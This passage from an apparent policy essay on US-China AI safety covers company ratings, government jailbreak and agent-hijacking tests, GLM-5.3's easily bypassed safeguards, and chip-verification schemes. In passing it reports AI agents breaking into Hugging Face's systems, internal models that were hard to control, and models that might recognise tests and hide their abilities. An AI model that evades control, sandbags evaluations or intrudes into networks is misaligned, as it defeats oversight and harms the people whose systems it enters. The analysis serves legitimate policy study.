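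The index favours companies that publish a lot. Ten of the 37 indicators measure information sharing, and reviewers can't give credit for tests they don't know about. The Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, almost word for word: publish a safety framework, do more safety research instead of deferring to the government, and set up a whistleblower policy. The repetition may mean that the reviewers knew little about what happens inside each company.

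A developer can still be at fault for not disclosing how it handles risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Z.ai (then known as Zhipu) and Mistral both promised to publish a framework for severe risks by early 2025. According to the index, neither had published a full one by June 2026.

Chinese developers have a domestic framework for managing frontier risks, though they don't have to adopt it. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as self-replication, deception and help with biological weapons. None crossed a red line, but the testers couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.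 The tests show that Chinese researchers can look for the same dangers as Western ones, but reveal little about today's models.

### What the American government found in Chinese models

Testing a model reveals things its developer doesn't publish. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. The American government has its own testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

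In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates".

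The American government promotes its own AI industry, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese models. The recent model assessments listed on the website of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, are all of Chinese models. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. In May CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. That evaluation didn't cover safeguards. In July CAISI (2026) called the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "mixed". The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

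In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of a set of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent when asked in English. This is evidence of censorship, but it does not show whether the model could escape control or help someone build a weapon.

Kimi K3's test was more relevant to catastrophe. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the higher scores show that, without safeguards, those models were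 more dangerous than Kimi K3. The scores don't show that the American models were less protected. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part in the testing, which makes the result harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require the company to stop training a model that reached a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in the February 2026 version. An executive defended the change by saying that one company shouldn't bind itself alone while its "competitors are blazing ahead".

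Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyses the February version, Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and it could adopt them at a similar cost. A competitor with better safeguards can therefore lead Anthropic to improve its own, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop if a less careful competitor continues.

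The change also affects protection against theft. GovAI notes that Anthropic now treats RAND's Security Level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Defences at that level can resist most operations by the most capable state hackers. If China stole a frontier model from Anthropic, the company could not recall it, just as Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3. A company that wants to keep advanced chips from China therefore has a particular reason to protect its models from Chinese spies, whatever its competitors do.

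OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

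The argument for the clause is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If anyone can download a model that writes effective cyberattacks, a criminal whom OpenAI refuses can use that model instead, so OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm. But a competitor's poorly controlled AI doesn't make OpenAI's own AI safer. If either system could escape and cause a catastrophe, a second careless developer adds to the danger.

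Conditional promises also make sense in an assurance game. But one careless company can release all the others from their promises, much as players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment took more risks after a rival had done so. OpenAI's conditions should slow this chain reaction, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The clauses don't mention China, so the competitor could be Moonshot, but it could also be xAI, which has a lower grade than two of the three Chinese companies in the index. Reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published frameworks to check for a similar clause. Companies that weakened their public commitments may still be more careful than companies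 that never made them.

### What happens before release

The most serious risks may arise before the public sees a model. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

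METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the acceleration is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current models do.

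This is better evidence than a company's description of itself, because METR had access to internal data and publicly contradicted Anthropic's report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, and in Ding's model a safety warning can encourage a competitor. The redactions also mean that a Chinese official reading the assessment can see that Anthropic is accelerating but can't check most of the best evidence.

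Outsiders know even less about acceleration at Chinese companies, none of which is known to have given an independent evaluator similar access. These companies have less computing power for research, but their internal progress could still be faster than their releases suggest.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

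OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. A model can escape or sabotage research even if it is never released. In July the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before letting many employees use it.

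The Axios report doesn't show what share of employees have these fears, and no similar report has come from a Chinese laboratory. Employees there may be less worried because their models are less capable, or they may be less willing to talk to a reporter. American companies can discourage criticism too. The index faults Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### GLM-5.3 and the risks of open weights

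On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed the release of its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime it gave access to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos Preview. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He said the delay showed that Chinese companies were getting more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights.

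Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so the growth was partly deliberate. Z.ai also admitted that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once they had the weights.

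Six weeks after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing model and gains if customers distrust Z.ai, but its finding is consistent with the government tests of earlier Chinese models.

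Anthropic and Z.ai took similar precautions for different lengths of time. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and offered the public a model of the same class, with safeguards, about two months later. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used the restricted model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai gave defenders two weeks before anyone could download the weights, although the company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. By OpenAI's standard, GLM-5.3 might count as a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which would meet the first condition for OpenAI to relax its own safeguards.

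Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards prevented American frontier models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that open weights also let users keep their data private and adapt a model to their needs, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Outsiders can examine an open Chinese model more thoroughly than a closed American one, which supports part of Beijing's case for openness.

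But the developer of an open model can't ban an abusive user, repair a safeguard on copies people have already downloaded, or withdraw the model. Defenders who have the best closed models get some time to prepare before similar abilities become freely available, but UK AISI found that this period had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Open models can also be very cheap to run. One long attempt at the institute's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

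It is less clear how much harm this has caused. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. However, on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

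GLM-5.3's release at the end of August could explain the timing, but so could other factors, including better tools for running agents. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, so Lambert's lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring. The resold access also shows that keeping a model closed doesn't prevent all misuse, although the developer can cut off accounts it catches. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

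### Nationality, money, lead or law

Nationality doesn't explain these differences well, since xAI scores below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral comes last. Tests of safeguards also tend to compare closed American models with open-weight Chinese ones, so part of the apparent national difference may come from the choice to release weights. That choice probably doesn't explain all of it, because CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included an open-weight OpenAI model among the American ones.

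Money doesn't explain much of the difference in scores either. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai but has almost the same score, and Meta and xAI spend heavily on AI without matching Anthropic's score. Safety testing also costs much less than training a frontier model.

A company's position in the race fits the grades better. The three highest-rated companies also make the strongest models, which would make sense if a lead gives a developer room to be careful. Stronger models may also create dangers that a developer has to address. Z.ai's delay supports the second explanation, because the company became more cautious when its model got better at hacking, even though it was still behind. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause despite its lead, and nine companies are too few to separate these causes.

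Laws affect what AI companies publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Future of Life Institute says that American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Mistral ranked last despite strict European rules, so such rules don't guarantee that companies will be careful. If Beijing required its developers to publish frameworks as California does, their grades could rise quickly, but outsiders would still need to test the models to find out whether they had become safer.

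## Verification, inspections and government talks

A government that could check what its rival was doing with AI would need to guess less. But the easiest things to check are physical, such as how many chips a building holds, while judgments about whether a rival is careful or reckless mostly concern what its engineers do with those chips. Both governments might refuse inspections thorough enough to find that out.

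### What an inspector might learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for both, because of a transparency-security trade-off. A state won't sign an agreement unless inspections can catch cheating, but inspections that thorough may also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses to its rival. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without endangering the inspected state, and for some weapons no such level exists.

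A state may refuse weapons inspections because it is cheating, or because it fears that they will help other countries spy on it or attack it. In the 1990s, American intelligence officers used United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors partly because it feared such spying and attacks, but other governments took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles.

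The same problem would arise with AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a single model. A Chinese company declares a training run that used 20,000 chips for 50 days. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the run used about 0.86 × 10²⁶, which is within the limit. But the data centre holds another 10,000 chips, and if the company had used those for the run too, the total would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁶.

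To confirm that the company kept to the limit, an American inspector has to find out what the other 10,000 chips were doing. If they were analysing satellite photographs of American ships for the Chinese navy, the inspector would learn how much computing power the navy uses, where it is and possibly how to attack it. A Chinese inspector in a data centre that served the Pentagon would learn just as much.

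A narrower check might avoid this. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, so the inspector could measure the traffic on the cables between the two groups without reading it. If there was very little, the other 10,000 chips probably took no part in the training. Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a check that revealed only compliance would remove the trade-off.

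Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. If a state gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 4 when inspectors catch it, a 20 per cent chance of detection removes the expected gain from cheating. If it gains 9 and loses only 1, the chance has to be 90 per cent. The gain from cheating will probably grow as AI gets more powerful, and a state close to a decisive strategic advantage may not fear punishment. Inspections would then have to become more intrusive at a time when both states had more to hide.

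### Finding chips and data centres

An agreement would probably begin with a count of chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so governments could record each one as it left the factory and track it to a data centre. This would show how much computing power a country had and where. A state could get around the count by smuggling chips, building an undeclared factory, reporting working chips as broken or renting computing power abroad.

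American export controls are a rough test of chip tracking, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own supply. If they succeed, Nvidia's sales records will be less useful for estimating how many chips China has, and a reliable count will require inspectors in Chinese factories.

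Chips sold before the count began are harder to find, but they make up a smaller share of the total each year. The world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled annually since 2022, according to figures in Gordon Goldstein (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. At that rate, if inspectors missed a tenth of today's chips but tracked every new one, the missing chips would be about 3 per cent of the total after a year and 1 per cent after two. A count this accurate is good enough to judge who is ahead, but it may not be enough to enforce a strict limit on training, because a tiny share of the world's chips can train a capable model.

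Satellites can spot a large data centre from its size, cooling equipment and power lines, and its electricity use gives some idea of how busy it is. Researchers already use satellite photographs to follow the construction of big AI sites. A state could try to avoid detection by building underground, putting the chips inside a factory that already used a lot of power, or dividing the work among small sites.

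How much these methods would miss depends on the limit. One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow. The table assumes that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

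| Chips working together | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 390 | 1 month | 0.5 megawatts |
| 58,000 | 5 hours | 80 megawatts |

A satellite could easily find the building with 58,000 chips, which would use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. But 390 chips would use only about as much as a large office building. Scher and colleagues would therefore combine power monitoring with factory records, compulsory reports, spying, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

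### Inspectors and checks built into chips

Inspectors inside a data centre could compare serial numbers with factory records, look for undeclared machines and examine logs of what the chips had run. Surprise visits would leave the owner less time to move equipment or alter the logs. But inspectors can visit only the sites they know about or suspect. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases, but neither the United States nor China is known to have let the other inspect an AI data centre.

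Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the inspectors' work by showing whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one. An owner might try to break such a mechanism, feed it false information or use chips without one. The closest thing in use is optional Nvidia software that estimates which country a chip is in but doesn't show what the chip is doing.

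Each government would also have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to control it or take data from it. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials who feared back doors would be reluctant to accept an American device that reported on Chinese chips, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese one.

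*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, describes six layers of checks, to avoid relying on any single device. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer independently had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88 per cent.

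Different layers of verification might fail together, since a government able to silence whistleblowers might also be able to tamper with the verification devices. Much of the equipment still needs to be built and tested against people trying to defeat it. Whistleblowers would be in particular danger in China, and American secrecy laws would also discourage engineers on military projects from speaking out.

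### Testing a rival's model

A protected evaluation would let inspectors test a model without getting a copy of its weights. Both sides would first examine a sealed computer. The developer would load the model, the inspectors would load their questions, and only an agreed result, such as a score, would leave the machine. The inspectors would also keep their questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to pass.

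OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using an old and harmless model. Two rival governments would find it harder. A developer might submit a safer model than the one it uses, or the model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. Inspectors could catch a substitution by comparing the model's digital fingerprint with one recorded at the end of training, but someone they trusted would have to record it at the training site.

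A government can test a rival's open-weight models without asking permission, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. Chinese testers can't do the same with America's closed models, at least not with the safeguards switched off. The American government therefore knows more about released Chinese models than the Chinese government knows about released American ones. Neither has a reliable view of what the other's laboratories have not released.

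### What a count leaves out

Counting a country's computers can show how fast it could develop AI, but not how careful it is. Suppose two companies each run 50,000 chips. One uses a quarter of its chips to test its models and study how to control them, while the other uses all of its chips to make its models more capable. Their data centers would look the same from above and might use the same amount of electricity. Even an inspector with full logs might struggle to tell the companies apart, because safety and capability research often use similar experiments. The logs also wouldn't show whether an engineer who found a serious fault could stop a release.

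Limits on computing power weaken over time because better methods let developers achieve more with the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues would deal with this by banning some kinds of AI research. The ban is probably the hardest part of their plan to verify, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and try it on a few chips.

A government with enough power to stop such research could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is smaller than if things continue as now. They also accept that inspections may leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely would find them absurd, however good the inspections were.

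### Is there enough time?

In June 2026 Anthropic called for AI companies in several countries to develop ways to check that the others had slowed down or stopped. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, supports the attempt but expects it to be extremely difficult. He quotes Anthropic's warnings that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that the equipment has many ordinary uses, and that earlier inspection systems took decades to build.

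Goldstein adds that a global pause cannot be achieved without China. He says Beijing has shown some interest in safeguards, but mostly to reduce America's lead. He offers no evidence about Beijing's motives, and American officials have mixed motives too. In July, former officials told Chow (2026) that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a sensible reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials who read the article a reason to disclose little.

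Nuclear arms control suggests that inspections can start quickly once leaders want them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. The United States created an inspection agency the next month, and inspectors were visiting Soviet bases by July 1988. But the two countries had long monitored each other's missiles by satellite, and the missiles were large and distinctive.

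Negotiators also found ways to protect secrets. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the inspected country could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Measuring the traffic between two groups of chips without reading it would follow the same principle.

New START also shows how easily inspections can stop. The pandemic paused them in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Missile forces change slowly, so the United States and Russia could still make fair guesses about each other's. AI changes faster, so a few months without inspections would matter far more.

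Harack and colleagues think the leading states could build a strong verification system for AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would be fast for diplomacy, but the final sprint in Gan's model lasts only 18 months.

A deal might also have to include other countries fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. If the United States paused alone today, the Chinese company would probably catch up sooner than that estimate, because the gap between released models is now about three months.

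### Talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without reaching an agreement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not provide for inspections. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to study each country's nuclear command system, which both governments would be very reluctant to show a rival.

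The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Public pressure for a slower pace grew over the summer. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement came out in July, and in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States to coordinate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

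Washington had the narrower aim of discussing joint monitoring of cyberattacks directed by AI in its September talks with Beijing, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the discussion in New York during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI held as part of the trade talks. Including AI in the trade talks got senior officials involved, but it also meant that AI safety was discussed alongside tariffs.

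On the day Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, Trump said he expected no agreement on AI guardrails. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said, adding that this was also China's position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But at the summit, which ran from 23 to 25 September, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

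*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese text used "AI" and "in November". Neither text limited what either country could build.

### The incident channel

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before something goes wrong. For example, an American AI agent could break into a Chinese power company's network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack, the danger that worries Xiao.

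But Beijing would have to believe the warning, and a government that was attacking deliberately could make the same claim. To prove that the break-in was an accident, Washington might have to hand over the agent's logs, and with them details of a secret model or of the weaknesses the agent had exploited. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies to telephone calls as well as inspections.

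The channel also needs rules about when to use it. Even the weakly enforced convention that followed Chernobyl describes which accidents a country must report. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

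### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, which left little time for the details of model testing. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

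It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions one in its account of the summit. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the summit itself as the November round. Neither account describes any sharing of test methods or says that the incident channel has started operating.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the Lima statement by covering conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

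The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention such an agreement. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only "major" actions. The difference could be large, since an army might not consider a strike on a single building major. Even the broader version might not have protected the school in Minab from outdated intelligence. A rival would also find it very hard to verify compliance, because satellites can't show how long an officer looked at a target before approving it.

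Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi and Trump expected to meet again in Miami in December, and may make the November promises more concrete then.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer because that serves its interests, whatever the other does. Talks would help them do this better. For example, they could share ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operators. Americans could also learn from how China registers models. Experts outside government could discuss the less sensitive subjects.

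The talks would also build confidence that a rival understands the danger, without requiring either country to trust the other's intentions or open a data centre. An official who can explain how testers tried to make a model escape, and why some of the tests failed, has shown that someone in his government has studied the problem.

Understanding the risks may not be enough to change policy. Hegseth knew about imperfect alignment when he put speed first, and a Chinese official could do the same. The experts who impress their foreign counterparts may also have no influence at home. Sheehan's approach would therefore help much more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. He concedes that it may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

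Sheehan also opposes using the talks to bargain. If Chinese officials offer to do more on safety only in return for American chips, he thinks Washington should refuse, because half-hearted safety work done as a favour to another country won't succeed. Salib, by contrast, wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a deal. They disagree less than it seems, because what a government can sensibly bargain for depends on what it can check. Washington or Beijing could reasonably offer something in return for a rival switching off 10,000 chips, which inspectors can confirm. Neither should offer much for a promise that the rival's engineers will do their best to make a model safe, because inspectors can't confirm that they are doing so.
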